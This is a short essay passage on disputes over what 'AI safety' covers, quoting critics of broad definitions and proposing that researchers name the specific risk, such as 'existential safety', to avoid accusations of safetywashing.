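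Critics have objected to each of these extensions. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also handling discrimination and retraining workers who lose their jobs. Others object to including existential risk because they associate it with philosophical movements they don't support. Fearnley and Habli note that how a field is defined influences which risks get funding and whose expertise counts.

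Much of this dispute would disappear if people named the risk they were working on. Some researchers think extinction is far-fetched and work on making medical or hiring software less harmful. This makes AI safer in the ordinary sense, so accusing them of safetywashing is unfair. The accusation becomes reasonable when they or their employer present the same work as preparation for misaligned systems without explaining the connection. Some people already use "existential safety" for the narrower goal of preventing extinction. Using that term would let a company that halves its chatbot's bad medical advice take full credit for it, and would let donors who want to prevent extinction see that this is a different project.
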